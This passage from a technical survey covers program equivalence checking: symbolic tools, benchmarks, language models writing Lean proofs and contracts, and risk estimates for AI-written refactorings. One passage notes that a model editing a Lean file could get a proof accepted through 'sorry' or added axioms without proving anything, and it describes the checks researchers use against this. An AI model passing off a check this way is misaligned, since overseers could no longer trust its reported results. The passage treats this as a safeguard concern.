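    if (x > 9)  return Math.tan(x);
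    return Math.tan(x) < 0 ? -1 : 0;
}
double v2(double x) {
    if (x <= 0) return 2;
    if (x > 9)  return Math.tan(2 * x);
    return Math.tan(2 * x) < 0 ? -1 : 0;
}
```

For x ≤ 0, the programs return 1 and 2, so they are not equivalent. For x > 9, the solver must compare tan(x) with tan(2x), but Z3, the widely used solver in this experiment, can't fully reason about tangents.

Differential symbolic execution (DSE), a method from 2008, builds a complete summary of each program before comparing them. It returns "unknown" for this pair because the summaries contain tangent functions. Partition-based regression verification (PRV) compares one group of inputs at a time and can stop at the first proven difference. The tool PASDA also works this way, so it proves that the programs differ using only the inputs with x ≤ 0.

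PASDA runs both versions inside one combined program and compares their return values and the types of any exceptions. In principle, this would expose the Extract Method bug from IntelliJ IDEA, where the new version crashes, but that bug involves an array, and PASDA's underlying software only partly supports arrays.

### Skipping unchanged code

A refactoring usually leaves much of a program alone, and a checker can avoid analyzing that part by replacing it with an uninterpreted function. This is a placeholder with one known property, that equal inputs give equal outputs. Take a Python function that ends like this:

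```python
y = is_weekend(day)    # unchanged; always 0 or 1
return y + y           # the new version returns 2 * y
```

If U(day) stands for the unchanged call to `is_weekend`, the solver has to show that U(day) + U(day) equals 2 × U(day). That is true whatever the function does, so the proof doesn't depend on its code.

The placeholder can also hide a fact needed to prove equivalence. Suppose the old version returns `y * y` and the new one returns `y`. They are equivalent because y is always 0 or 1. But the solver, which represents y as U(day), can set it to 2 and report that the versions return 4 and 2, which never happens when the code runs.

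ARDiff, a Java tool from 2020, deals with this by replacing one placeholder at a time with the original code and checking again. It prioritizes placeholders that occur a different number of times in the two versions, or whose value could determine whether the versions are equivalent regardless of the other placeholders. Among these, it first restores code with less loop nesting and less nonlinear arithmetic. PASDA uses the same process but first tries to compare the full programs without placeholders.

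PEQcheck reduces the work by checking only the changed segments of C code. Jakobs (2021), in *PEQcheck*, illustrates this with a loop rewritten to run on several threads:

```c
// Before
sum = N;
for (j = N - 1; j >= 0; j--) sum += j;

// After
sum = 0;
#pragma omp parallel for reduction(+:sum)
for (i = 1; i <= N; i++) sum += i;
```

Both functions then return `sum + 2`. PEQcheck uses an ordinary program verifier to try to prove that the two sums match for every `N`. The final values of `i` and `j` don't matter because no later code reads them.

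### Handling loops

Loops are difficult because a program may repeat them any number of times. The simplest approach, used by the LLVM checker Alive2, is to unroll the loop, which means writing out a fixed number of repetitions and checking those. Liao and colleagues note that a low limit misses bugs that appear only in later repetitions, while a high limit can make the formula too large to solve.

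Another example from Glock and colleagues shows the effect of such a limit:

```java
double v1(int x, double y) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 1; i++) { x += 0; }
    return x + y + 1;
}
double v2(int x, double y) {
    for (int i = 0; i < x; i++) { x *= 1; }
    return 1 + x + y;
}
```

Neither loop changes `x`, but the second repeats `x` times. With a limit of ten repetitions, the analysis doesn't reach a result for any `x` above 10.

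RVT, short for Regression Verification Tool, can prove some equivalences for any number of repetitions. It first converts each loop into a recursive function, meaning one that calls itself. These two functions add the numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def total1(n):
    if n <= 0: return 0
    return n + total1(n - 1)

def total2(n):
    if n < 1: return 0
    return total2(n - 1) + n
```

RVT replaces both inner calls with the same placeholder, U(n − 1). It then only has to check that n + U(n − 1) equals U(n − 1) + n, and that both functions return 0 for the same inputs. This is a proof by induction, because it shows that if the functions agree on n − 1, they also agree on n. RVT starts with the functions at the bottom of the program's call graph and works upward, replacing each pair it has proved equivalent with a shared placeholder.

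The method usually fails if the inner calls have different inputs. Sayedoff and Strichman give the example of two versions of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. For n = 4, one version calls itself with 3 and 2, and the other with 2 and 1. Their extension of RVT expands the call with 3 into calls with 2 and 1, so that both versions depend on the same inputs. But no such expansion can align a function that sums an array from start to end with one that sums it from end to start, even though this is an ordinary change.

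A joint invariant is more flexible. It is a statement about the variables of both programs that remains true as their loops run. Zhou, Heath and Harris (2017), in *Completely Automated Equivalence Proofs*, compare two ways to count the zeros at the end of n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. This is a lightly rewritten version:

```java
int zeros1(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    while (n >= 5) { n /= 5; total += n; }
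    return total;
}
int zeros2(int n) {
    int x = 0, y = n / 5;
    while (y != 0) { x += y; y /= 5; }
    return x;
}
```

Let n be its current value in `zeros1`. For n ≥ 0, the joint invariant is total = x and y = n/5, with division rounding down. A proof has three steps:

1. At the start, total and x are both 0, and y is n/5.
2. If the invariant holds, both loops continue or both stop, because n ≥ 5 exactly when y ≠ 0. If they continue, they add the same amount to total and x and divide both n and y by 5, so y still equals n/5.
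3. When the loops stop, total = x, so the functions return the same value.

The condition n ≥ 0 is necessary. For n = −10, `zeros1` returns 0 and `zeros2` returns −2. The coding problem rules out negative numbers, but the condition must also appear in the checker's formula.

Zhou and colleagues' tool, Pequod, looks for joint invariants automatically. It proved equivalence for all nine pairs of short contest solutions it was tested on, while a method that summarized each program separately proved one and ran out of time on the other eight. Pequod also reached a verdict on another 360 pairs, but many were very simple, including 51 pairs of programs that read two numbers and print their sum.

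SymDiff, a Microsoft tool, relates whole procedures using summaries, which are formulas that link the inputs and outputs of both versions. It translates the code into an intermediate language that has its own verifier. According to Zhou and colleagues, it requires programs to have either no loops or hand-written markers showing where the two versions line up.

### Four tools on 141 program pairs

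Glock and colleagues compared PASDA, PRV, ARDiff and DSE on a benchmark created for ARDiff. It has 141 pairs of Java programs, of which 73 are equivalent and 68 are not. The programs average 53 lines, and the longest has 201. The original PRV tool wasn't available, so a reduced version of PASDA stood in for it. These are the results with a limit of one hour per pair:

| Tool | Equivalent pairs proved equivalent | Different pairs proved different | All pairs left undecided |
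|---|---|---|---|
| PASDA | 51 of 73 (70%) | 53 of 68 (78%) | 37 of 141 (26%) |
| PRV (stand-in) | 42 of 73 (58%) | 53 of 68 (78%) | 46 of 141 (33%) |
| ARDiff | 49 of 73 (67%) | 37 of 68 (54%) | 55 of 141 (39%) |
| DSE | 30 of 73 (41%) | 21 of 68 (31%) | 90 of 141 (64%) |

None of the tools wrongly proved two programs equivalent or non-equivalent. However, Glock and colleagues had first fixed two bugs that made ARDiff and the version of DSE based on it report differences that didn't exist.

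Giving PASDA more time helped surprisingly little. It settled 86 pairs within ten seconds and only 104 within an hour.

For undecided pairs, PASDA can output a tentative label based on the paths it checked. At the one-hour limit, it labeled 27 pairs "maybe equivalent", and 8 of them were not equivalent. A team that accepted these labels along with the proofs would accept 8 of the 68 non-equivalent pairs, raising the false acceptance rate from zero to 12%.

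The benchmark is also fairly easy for these tools because its programs use only whole numbers and decimals, with no arrays, text or recursion. Glock and colleagues doubt that the results would carry over to larger real programs.

EqBench is harder because it includes arrays and text. Charalambous and colleagues ran ESBMC, a verifier for C, on all 272 C pairs in the benchmark, with a limit of five minutes per query. It reached a verdict on 70 of them (26%) and timed out or failed on the rest. It never reported that two programs were equivalent when they differed. It did report a difference in 14 pairs labeled "equivalent", but some of those labels are wrong.

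Language models then wrote contracts for the changed functions in the undecided pairs. A contract is a checkable statement of what a function requires, guarantees and may modify. ESBMC first proved that the old function met its contract, then checked the new function against the same contract. This raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106, depending on the model, but 24 to 26 of the new verdicts were false alarms according to the benchmark's labels.

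The contracts also did little to help approve changes. All the new verdicts that matched the benchmark's labels were for pairs with real differences. The one new verdict of "equivalent" was for a pair that the benchmark labels different, although the two versions agree on every input for which the old one terminates.

### Where the tools fail

Loops account for much of what symbolic checkers leave unsettled. If a loop contains one `if` statement and runs ten times, there can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through it. Comparing two such programs can involve over a million pairs of paths, although a checker can quickly dismiss many of them as impossible. With a five-minute limit, PASDA failed to settle an average of 29% of the input groups it identified for each pair of programs. About two-thirds of those unsettled groups had reached the limit on loop repetitions.

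Nonlinear arithmetic, such as multiplying two unknowns, is another obstacle. No algorithm can decide every formula that adds and multiplies whole numbers of unlimited size. If the numbers have a fixed number of bits, a solver could eventually find the answer, but the circuit for multiplying two 32-bit numbers combines 1,024 products of individual bits. This helps explain why Alive2 timed out on some small compiler changes in the experiment by Liao and colleagues. It confirmed 20 of 30 valid changes that had no loops and used fixed integer sizes.

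A checker runs faster on integers with fewer bits, but the result may not apply to wider integers. For example, a compiler can replace `x / 200 > 1` with `false` if `x` is an unsigned 8-bit integer, because `x` is at most 255. The same replacement is wrong for 16-bit integers, because `x` can be 600, and 600 / 200 is 3.

The heap, the memory where a program keeps its objects, is difficult because two variables may refer to the same object:

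```java
a.value = 1;
b.value = 2;
return a.value;
```

This returns 1 if `a` and `b` refer to different objects and 2 if they refer to the same one, so swapping the first two lines is safe only if the objects are different. Five variables can share objects in 52 ways, and ten variables in 115,975. Arrays and linked lists can also require invariants about every element, and Zhou and colleagues describe finding such invariants automatically as an open research problem.

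Library code may be unavailable, or it may involve mathematics that the solver can't fully handle, as `Math.tan` does. Substituting a placeholder for the library call helps if both versions make the same call with the same input, but not if a refactoring replaces one library function with another, because the checker then has to know what both functions do.

Many refactorings also don't meet the tools' input requirements. RVT, SymDiff and ESBMC's equivalence check all assume the old and new functions have the same signature, meaning the same parameters and types. Charalambous and colleagues describe it as an open problem to check equivalence when a refactoring reorders, splits or merges parameters.

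### What a proof leaves out

A checker proves a statement about its mathematical model of a program. If that model puts no size limit on integers, the checker can correctly prove `mid1` and `mid2` equivalent even though the real Java functions differ.

The pair of Java loops that leave `x` unchanged has the same problem. Glock and colleagues present the programs as equivalent, which they are in ordinary mathematics but not in Java. When x = −1 and y = 10⁻¹⁷, `v1` first adds −1 and 10⁻¹⁷, which rounds to −1, then adds 1 and returns 0. `v2` first adds 1 and −1, then adds 10⁻¹⁷ and returns 10⁻¹⁷. PASDA classified this pair as "maybe equivalent", so it didn't produce a false proof. But if the benchmark's labels rely on the same idealized arithmetic, the tools' perfect record also depends on it.

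Whether one version can replace the other also depends on the language. In C, the overflow in `mid1` is undefined behavior, so under LLVM's refinement rules a compiler may replace `mid1` with `mid2` when 0 ≤ a ≤ b, since `mid2` never overflows for these inputs. The reverse replacement is invalid. In Java, overflow has a defined result, so neither replacement preserves behavior for all of these inputs.

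Threads can invalidate a proof based on placeholders because, as Jakobs points out, a function may return different results for the same input if another thread changes shared data during the call. Several older tools assume this can't happen, so they are unsound for parallel programs. RVT, PEQcheck and Pequod also prove only partial equivalence, so the new version might still run forever.

### Checkers and language models on the same problems

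No one appears to have published a test of language models on the 141 pairs used to evaluate PASDA. The closest comparison on software is a study of equivalence proofs by Wang and colleagues, in which models broke each proof into small claims. The models had accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the SMT solver cvc5 refuted (6.6%). EquiBench's assembly pairs can't provide a fair comparison because the benchmark includes an equivalent pair only if a verifier could prove the equivalence.

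When a checker returns "unknown", a language model can still give a verdict, though without any guarantee. A team could therefore run a checker first and use a model only for the undecided cases. Suppose that 260 of 1,000 refactorings change behavior and that the checker performs as well as PASDA did with a one-hour limit. The checker would prove about 517 refactorings safe and 203 faulty, leaving 223 safe and 57 faulty ones undecided. A model that is right 90% of the time would accept about 6 of the undecided faulty refactorings and reject about 22 of the safe ones. If it judged all 1,000 by itself, it would accept 26 faulty refactorings and reject 74 safe ones.

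This estimate is optimistic because a checker will settle far fewer changes in ordinary software than in a benchmark of small numerical programs. The cases it leaves undecided may also be harder for the model.

### Chip design

Equivalence checking is routine in chip design. Engineers describe a chip in code, and software translates the code into a network of logic gates. A formal checker then tests whether the network behaves like the code. Engineers also use the checker to compare two versions of the code and to check late changes to a design.

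Symbolic equivalence checking suits chips better than most software. A circuit has a fixed number of bits and no heap, so the checker avoids some of the hardest problems in checking software, although a circuit can still have too many possible states for it to handle. Companies also have a strong incentive to find faults early, because a mistake in a manufactured chip can require an expensive new production run. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes up 60% to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule.

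Language models assist in this work, but formal tools still determine whether two designs are equivalent. One system in the survey, DeepRTL2, was trained to predict the checker's result. Its developers had GPT-4o rewrite hardware designs and used a conventional equivalence checker to label each rewrite. The trained system judged pairs of designs with 68.1% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues consider it useful mainly as a filter, since a prediction can't replace a proof.

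Other systems use the checker to correct the model. FormalRTL has a model write a hardware design and compares it with a reference program. If the two differ, the model uses the checker's feedback to revise the design.

Language models can also improve the checkers. In IC3-Evolve, a model proposes changes to the search strategy of a tool that proves properties of hardware designs. The system keeps a change only if the modified tool's proofs pass an independent check and its counterexamples work when replayed. The finished tool runs without a language model.

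## Can models produce equivalence proofs that a machine can check?

The symbolic checkers described above search for a proof and stop without an answer if the search takes too long. A language model can write the proof instead, and a simpler program can check it. Checking is much easier than searching because every step is already written out.

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, works this way. Here is a complete theorem and proof:

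```lean
theorem double (y : Nat) : y + y = 2 * y := by omega
```

The text before `:=` states that y + y equals 2 × y for every natural number y. `omega` is a tactic, a command that constructs a proof, and it uses a procedure for simple arithmetic. Lean then passes the finished proof to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules. If someone changes the theorem to `y * y = y`, no tactic can construct a proof that the kernel accepts, because the claim is false when y is 2.

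If a model's proof is wrong, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again, which takes time and money but doesn't let a false result through.

A model that can edit the Lean file could get it accepted without proving the programs equivalent. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a file can declare any statement to be an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof. Liao and colleagues therefore accept a proof of equivalence only if it passes the kernel, contains no `sorry`, relies only on Lean's standard axioms, and leaves the theorem and both programs unchanged.

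### A correct verdict with a gap in the argument

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how well models can prove equivalences that they usually recognize. One of their examples draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. For each pixel, the program updates two numbers, x and y, until they grow too large or it reaches a limit. It then starts again from zero for the next pixel. This simplified version leaves out y, and both programs begin with `px` and `total` at 0:

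```python
# Original
x = 0
while px < width:          # loop head
    it = 0
    while it < maxit and x*x < bound:
        x = x*x + cx
        it += 1
    total += it
    cx += 1
    px += 1
    if px < width:
        x = 0              # reset after a pixel

# Optimized
x = 0
first = True
while px < width:          # loop head
    if not first:
        x = 0              # reset before the next pixel
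    it = 0
    while it < maxit and x*x < bound:
        x = x*x + cx
        it += 1
    total += it
    cx += 1
    px += 1
    first = False
```

GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both correctly judged the full versions equivalent, but neither gave a complete argument. Opus's argument included the false claim that `x` has the same value in both programs at every visit to the loop head. For example, if `cx` starts at 1, `maxit` is 3 and `bound` is 100, `x` becomes 1, then 2, then 5 during the first pixel. At the next visit to the loop head, the original has already reset `x` to 0, but `x` is still 5 in the optimized version.

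Sol avoided the false claim by writing only that every pixel starts from zero, which is true. But its argument used induction over the pixels, which requires stating how the two programs are related at the loop head, and Sol never stated this.

The missing piece is a joint invariant. The counters always match, and the relation between the two values of x depends on the stage:

- Before the first pixel, x is 0 in both programs.
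- Between pixels, x is 0 in the original and can be anything in the optimized version, which is about to reset it.
- After the last pixel, x is the same in both programs.

The gap would matter if the code changed slightly. If both versions had the line `total += x` at the loop head, the original would add 0 and the optimized version would add 5, but Opus's claim would still imply that the totals match.

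### Proofs in small steps

Wang and colleagues designed a proof format that makes such gaps visible. Each step relates a piece C of one program to a piece D of the other, in the form C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′. This means that if the two programs start in states related by Φ, then C and D either both run forever or both stop in states related by Φ′. For example:

x := x + 1 ~ y := y + 2 : y = 2x ⇒ y = 2x

If y is twice x beforehand, it is still twice x afterwards, because y + 2 = 2(x + 1).

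To join two steps, the model has to show that the result of the first implies the starting condition of the second. An ordinary program checks that the model applied the proof rules correctly, and the SMT solver cvc5 checks the implications. In the Mandelbrot example, the check fails if the model uses Opus's original claim at the loop head. Opus eventually found the three-case invariant and completed an 87-step proof.

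A model can also leave a claim unproved and list it as an assumption. The proof then passes only if cvc5 can confirm that assumption.

The benchmark has 100 equivalent pairs in each of the two small languages described earlier. This table combines the results for both languages:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Proofs accepted without feedback | Proofs accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | Over 97% |
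| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | About 50% |
| All five | 90.6% | 56.4% | 79.7% |

Within a single language, the checker accepted 36% to 94% of proofs written without feedback. A model's verdicts poorly predicted whether its proofs would be accepted. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, recognized almost every equivalence but produced the fewest accepted proofs.

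Of the 436 proofs that failed without feedback, 170 were so badly formatted that the checker couldn't read them, so not all of the rejections reflect bad reasoning.

The feedback identified which steps had failed, and the models could revise the whole proof up to twice. This fixed 303 of the 436 failures. But the number of accepted proofs rose by only 233, so about 70 proofs that passed at first must have later been rejected. This is probably because the models were also asked to replace their assumptions with detailed proofs, which sometimes introduced new errors. Keeping the first accepted version of each proof would avoid this loss.

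### How much of the proof comes from the model

Some accepted proofs contain almost no reasoning by the model. Among proofs accepted without feedback, assumptions covered 16% of the program statements in Sol's and 30% in Opus's, but 94% in both Luna's and Qwen's. In 38 of Luna's 81 accepted proofs and 50 of Qwen's 80, the model proved nothing about any statement and left all the code to cvc5.

With feedback, the share of the code that GLM-5.3 left to the solver fell from 77% to 23%, but Luna and Qwen still left about three-quarters. On 146 pairs, both Sol and Luna ended with accepted proofs. Sol's proofs had no assumptions for 93 of these pairs, and Luna's had none for two.

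Someone who only wants to know whether a change is safe doesn't need to know whether the model or the solver did the proving, but this matters for predicting how well the method would handle harder programs. Wang and colleagues included only pairs that cvc5 could confirm, so leaving the proving to the solver was a better strategy here than it would be on code that cvc5 can't handle.

Loops caused many of the false assumptions. In one case, GLM-5.3 had to relate a loop that calculates `w = c * f` to one that calculates `w = c * 2`. The loops agree because f is always 2, but GLM's invariant required only that the variables have equal values in both programs. That also allows c = −3 and f = −1, for which the loops calculate 3 and −6. The programs were equivalent, but the invariant was too weak to prove it.

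Other proofs failed because their claims, though true, didn't follow from one another. Among Luna's first attempts whose assumptions were all true, 14% contained a false implication between claims, usually because one step didn't establish what the next required.

An accepted proof may not cover every case. The two languages allow integers of any size, but cvc5 normally checked claims using 16-bit integers and followed loops for 10 to 80 repetitions. For example, the claim n ≤ 32,767 is true for every signed 16-bit integer but false for any integer above that range. Wang and colleagues repeated some checks with unlimited integers, but mainly those that had been inconclusive. cvc5 also counted a counterexample only if both programs stopped, so it could miss cases where only one program runs forever.

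### Lean proofs in a single attempt

Models did far worse when they had to write complete Lean proofs without help. Lin and Chen (2026), in *OEIS-Equiv*, used number sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database. For each sequence, they paired a program found by automated search with one that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written from the database's description. Here is one pair, translated into Python:

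```python
def a(n):
    s = n // 3
    s = s * s - s          # a loop that runs once
    return s + n

def b(n):
    q, r = n // 3, n % 3
    return q * (q + 2) + r
```

The two functions match because, if n = 3q + r, where r is the remainder, the first returns q² − q + 3q + r, which simplifies to q² + 2q + r, and the second returns the same value.

The Lean proof is harder because it also has to handle different types of number. The search-generated program uses integers, and the other program uses natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0.

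Six models each had one attempt at 200 of these proofs, with no error messages from Lean:

| Method | Proofs found, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 1 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 |
| One-line Lean scripts | 21 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote one program in every pair but proved none of the equivalences. No two models proved the same equivalence, so the few successes may have been partly due to luck.

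The comparison favors the one-line scripts, because Lin and Chen tried 481 script templates and counted a task as solved if any of them worked, while each model had one attempt. Still, the best single script proved 17 equivalences, far more than any model.

Lin and Chen conclude that writing correct code and reasoning about it are different abilities. Their results are consistent with that, but their test also requires a third ability, writing a formal proof with no chance to correct it. Lean can reject an otherwise sound argument because of one misremembered lemma name. The valid proofs that Lin and Chen supplied for comparison are 9 to 1,012 lines long, and few programmers could write hundreds of lines of code that compile on the first try.

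### Lean proofs with feedback and an outline

Trivet, which Liao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, checks changes that the LLVM compiler toolkit might make to optimize code. It uses GPT-5.5 as an agent that reads Lean's error messages and can keep revising a proof for up to two hours. Trivet succeeded on nearly every problem it was tested on.

Trivet searches for a proof and a counterexample at the same time and stops as soon as Lean accepts either one. It settled 147 of 148 cases, proving all 74 valid changes correct and 73 of the 74 invalid ones incorrect.

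An ordinary program first writes a scaffold, an outline of the proof with gaps. LLVM's refinement rules give the new code a lot of freedom on inputs where the old code's behavior is undefined. The scaffold separates out those inputs and handles the routine cases automatically, and GPT-5.5 fills in the remaining gaps. To disprove a change, GPT-5.5 only has to suggest specific inputs, and Trivet turns them into a formal proof that the two versions differ.

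One valid change replaces a loop with a division. In Python, for positive a and b, it looks like this:

```python
def before(n, a, b):
    x, q = n // a, 0
    while x >= b:
        x -= b
        q += 1
    return q

def after(n, a, b):
    return n // (a * b)
```

The loop counts how many times b can be subtracted from x. GPT-5.5 supplied an invariant, which says that q + ⌊x/b⌋ always equals ⌊n/(ab)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For n = 29, a = 3 and b = 4, the values are:

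| | x | q | q + ⌊x/4⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| After one repetition | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| After two repetitions | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each repetition raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1, so their sum stays the same. When the loop stops, x is less than b, so ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q must equal ⌊n/(ab)⌋. The proof covers any number of repetitions, while Alive2 would check only a fixed number.

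Trivet's proofs can also cover every integer size at once. On 15 easier changes, Trivet typically took about eight minutes each, while Alive2 took less than a second. But Trivet can be faster on harder arithmetic. For example, if x and y are unsigned 32-bit integers and y isn't zero, then (x / y) × y is never greater than x. Trivet proved this in under six minutes, while Alive2 couldn't confirm it within two hours.

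The one unresolved case replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the multiplication x × n. The change is invalid when n is 0 and x is an ill-defined "poison" value, because the loop never reads x and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison. GPT-5.5 didn't find this counterexample in its five attempts, so Trivet returned no verdict.

### Why the two Lean experiments differ so much

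When Liao and colleagues removed the scaffold, GPT-5.5 still settled 121 of the 148 cases (82%), so the scaffold doesn't explain most of the difference between Trivet and OEIS-Equiv. It mainly made the work cheaper, cutting the average cost of proving a valid change without loops from $13.23 to $1.47.

Lean's feedback is probably a larger factor, since the agent could keep correcting a proof until it passed. Feedback also helped considerably in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But GPT-5.5 may be better at proving equivalence than the models Lin and Chen tested, and the compiler changes may be easier to prove. Running GPT-5.5 on OEIS-Equiv with and without Lean's error messages would help separate these causes.

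Trivet's success is also limited to a narrow kind of code. It supports integer operations but not memory or floating-point numbers, and it handles loops only when a single simple loop is replaced with loop-free code. The Extract Method bug in IntelliJ IDEA, for example, involves an array and an exception, neither of which Trivet supports.

### Writing a contract instead of a proof

A model can also write only a short description of the old code and leave the proof to a conventional verifier. In July 2026, Charalambous and colleagues applied this idea to C programs. Their example is `shrink` from the first section, where the new version also reduces a box's height but the caller reads only its width. They use this contract for the old version:

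```c
requires \valid(b) && \valid(o);  // both pointers are usable
assigns  o->w, o->h;              // only these may change
ensures  o->w == b->w - 2;        // nothing about the height
```

The contract is one-sided, meaning it describes only the old version. The C verifier ESBMC uses it in two checks. As before, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the old and new versions, and φ marks the behavior worth preserving. *C* is the contract, and ⟦*C*⟧(*x*) is the set of results it allows for input *x*.

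1. The contract must allow everything the old version can do: ⟦*f*₁⟧ ⊆ ⟦*C*⟧.
2. Every result that the contract allows must match the new version's result on the parts that φ concerns. This must hold for every input on which the old version satisfies φ.

Together, these checks are enough, because the old version's real result is one that the contract allows, so it must match the new version's result too.

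For a box 10 units wide and 6 high, the old version returns an 8 × 6 box and the new one returns an 8 × 4 box. The contract allows any box 8 units wide, so the widths always match and the change passes.

The example also shows what happens if the model writes a bad contract:

- If the contract says that the height falls by 2, it fails the first check, because the old version leaves the height alone.
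- If the contract says only that the width gets smaller, it passes the first check but also allows a width of 9. The second check then reports a difference that doesn't exist.
- If no input can meet the contract's requirements, the first check passes without testing anything. The tool looks for this case and reports it as inconclusive.

A bad contract can therefore cause a false alarm or leave the question open, but it can't produce a false proof of equivalence.

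In the EqBench results described earlier, the checker produced no false proofs under its own definition, and its counterexamples exposed the nine mislabeled pairs. But contracts led to almost no additional proofs of equivalence, so the method, though safe, was not very useful for approving changes.

Writing the contracts was not the main difficulty, at least for small programs. On another set of 51 C programs averaging about 20 lines, three models each wrote usable contracts for 36 to 40, usually on the first attempt. When a contract failed, the model could use ESBMC's counterexample to identify what to fix.

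### Proving a rule once

When the same kind of change occurs thousands of times, proving a general rule once avoids having to prove each change separately. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove such rules, which an ordinary program can then apply. The system translates scientific software from Fortran to Python rather than refactoring it, but the same idea could apply to the rules in a refactoring tool.

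One rule concerns `ANINT`, a Fortran function that rounds to the nearest whole number. Python's NumPy library has a similar function, `np.round`, but the two treat halves differently:

| Input | `ANINT` | `np.round` |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| −2.5 | −3 | −2 |

`ANINT` rounds halves away from zero, but `np.round` rounds them to the nearest even number. Treating the two as equivalent changed three calculated values from −4 to 4 in Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for simulating materials.

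Of 50 pieces of code that use `ANINT` or a related function, Claude Opus 4.6 mistranslated 46.5 on average, and the newer Opus 5.5 mistranslated 34.5.

In ForTress, a model writes the rule, a theorem saying that the rule preserves behavior, and a proof for Lean to check. If the proof attempts fail, the model looks for a counterexample. For the `np.round` rule, Lean confirmed that 2.5 is a counterexample. The model then wrote a new rule:

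```python
t = np.trunc(x)            # remove the fractional part
r = t + math.copysign(1.0, x) if abs(x - t) >= 0.5 else t
```

This moves one step away from zero if the fractional part is at least one half. Lean accepted a proof that the method is correct for every real number.

Dai and colleagues built up 193 rules while translating about 106,000 lines of Fortran. Of 188 formal reviews, 121 ended with a proof that the rule is sound, including 31 for rules that a counterexample had first shown to be wrong. Another 25 need a more detailed formal model or assumptions about outside code, and 42 are unfinished. The translated programs matched the original Fortran bit for bit in every test, so the tests alone wouldn't have shown which rules lacked proofs.

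### What people still have to trust

A proof concerns a formal model of a programming language, and that model can be wrong. Suppose someone represents a Python integer as a natural number in Lean. Lean can prove that `max(n - 1, 0)` always equals `n - 1`, because its subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero. In Python, the two expressions differ when n is 0. The proof would be valid, but the formal model wouldn't describe Python accurately. Liao and colleagues had to extend an existing Lean model of LLVM with several features, including immediate undefined behavior, so Trivet's results depend on those additions being accurate.

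People also have to check that the theorem expresses the property they want. The contract for `shrink` does not cover callers that read the height. In ForTress, 41 of the 121 soundness proofs hold only under extra conditions, so they don't apply to code that violates those conditions.

The checker could have a bug, and some checkers are easier to trust than others. Lean's kernel is small, and bugs elsewhere in Lean can't let a false proof through. ESBMC and cvc5 are much larger programs. The soundness theorem for contracts explicitly assumes that the verifier is correct.

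Finally, the code in the proof has to match the code that runs. In Trivet, an ordinary program translates the LLVM code into Lean. In ForTress, a language model writes both the Python rule and its formal description, and human experts compare them. The experts also review the formal models of Fortran and Python, since Lean can't check whether these match the real languages.

A proof about real numbers can easily miss a mismatch in rounding. Opus 5.5 sometimes translated `ANINT(x)` as `math.floor(x + 0.5)`. This is correct for nonnegative real numbers, and Lean could verify a proof of it. But Python uses floating-point numbers, and 0.49999999999999994 + 0.5 rounds to exactly 1.0, so the Python code returns 1 while `ANINT` returns 0.

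## What would justify an AI-written refactoring of safety-critical software?

Software is safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill someone, as with flight controls, car brakes and insulin pumps. An error rate that a web company would accept can be far too high for such software.

Suppose that 20% of a model's refactorings alter behavior, close to the rate that Dristi and Dwyer measured for GPT-4o. A second model then judges every refactoring. It catches 82.9% of the faulty ones and accepts 93.0% of the sound ones, as Ugare and Chandra's agent did with its template. For 1,000 refactorings, the results are:

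| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Rejected by the judge | 166 | 56 | 222 |
| Accepted by the judge | 34 | 744 | 778 |

About 4.4% of the accepted refactorings are still faulty. If a team adopts 100 of them and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.956¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

These rates come from different experiments, so the result is only an illustration. Dristi and Dwyer used short Python programs, while Ugare and Chandra used patches to larger projects and judged equivalence only by test results. The 82.9% also comes from only 70 pairs, and sampling error in that figure alone could put the faulty share anywhere from about 2.6% to 6.9%.

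Running tests before the judge reduces the risk. If the tests catch 78% of the faults, as in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, and the judge catches 82.9% of the rest, the share of accepted changes that are faulty falls to 1.0%. The chance of at least one fault in 100 accepted changes is still 63%. The real chance is probably higher, because faults that get past the tests may also be harder for the judge to catch.

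To bring that chance down to 5% without the tests, the judge would have to catch about 99.8% of the faulty refactorings.

Human programmers make faulty changes too. Charalambous and colleagues cite a study of major operating systems in which 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes made after release were incorrect. Companies that make safety-critical software therefore don't rely on the programmer being right, whether the programmer is a person or a model.

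### What a clean record proves

If each change is independently faulty with probability *p*, the chance of finding no faults in *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for random tests. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a team that thoroughly checks 300 accepted refactorings and finds no faults can be 95% confident that the faulty share is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that a judge misses fewer than 0.2% of faulty refactorings, the team would have to test it on about 1,500 of them without a miss.

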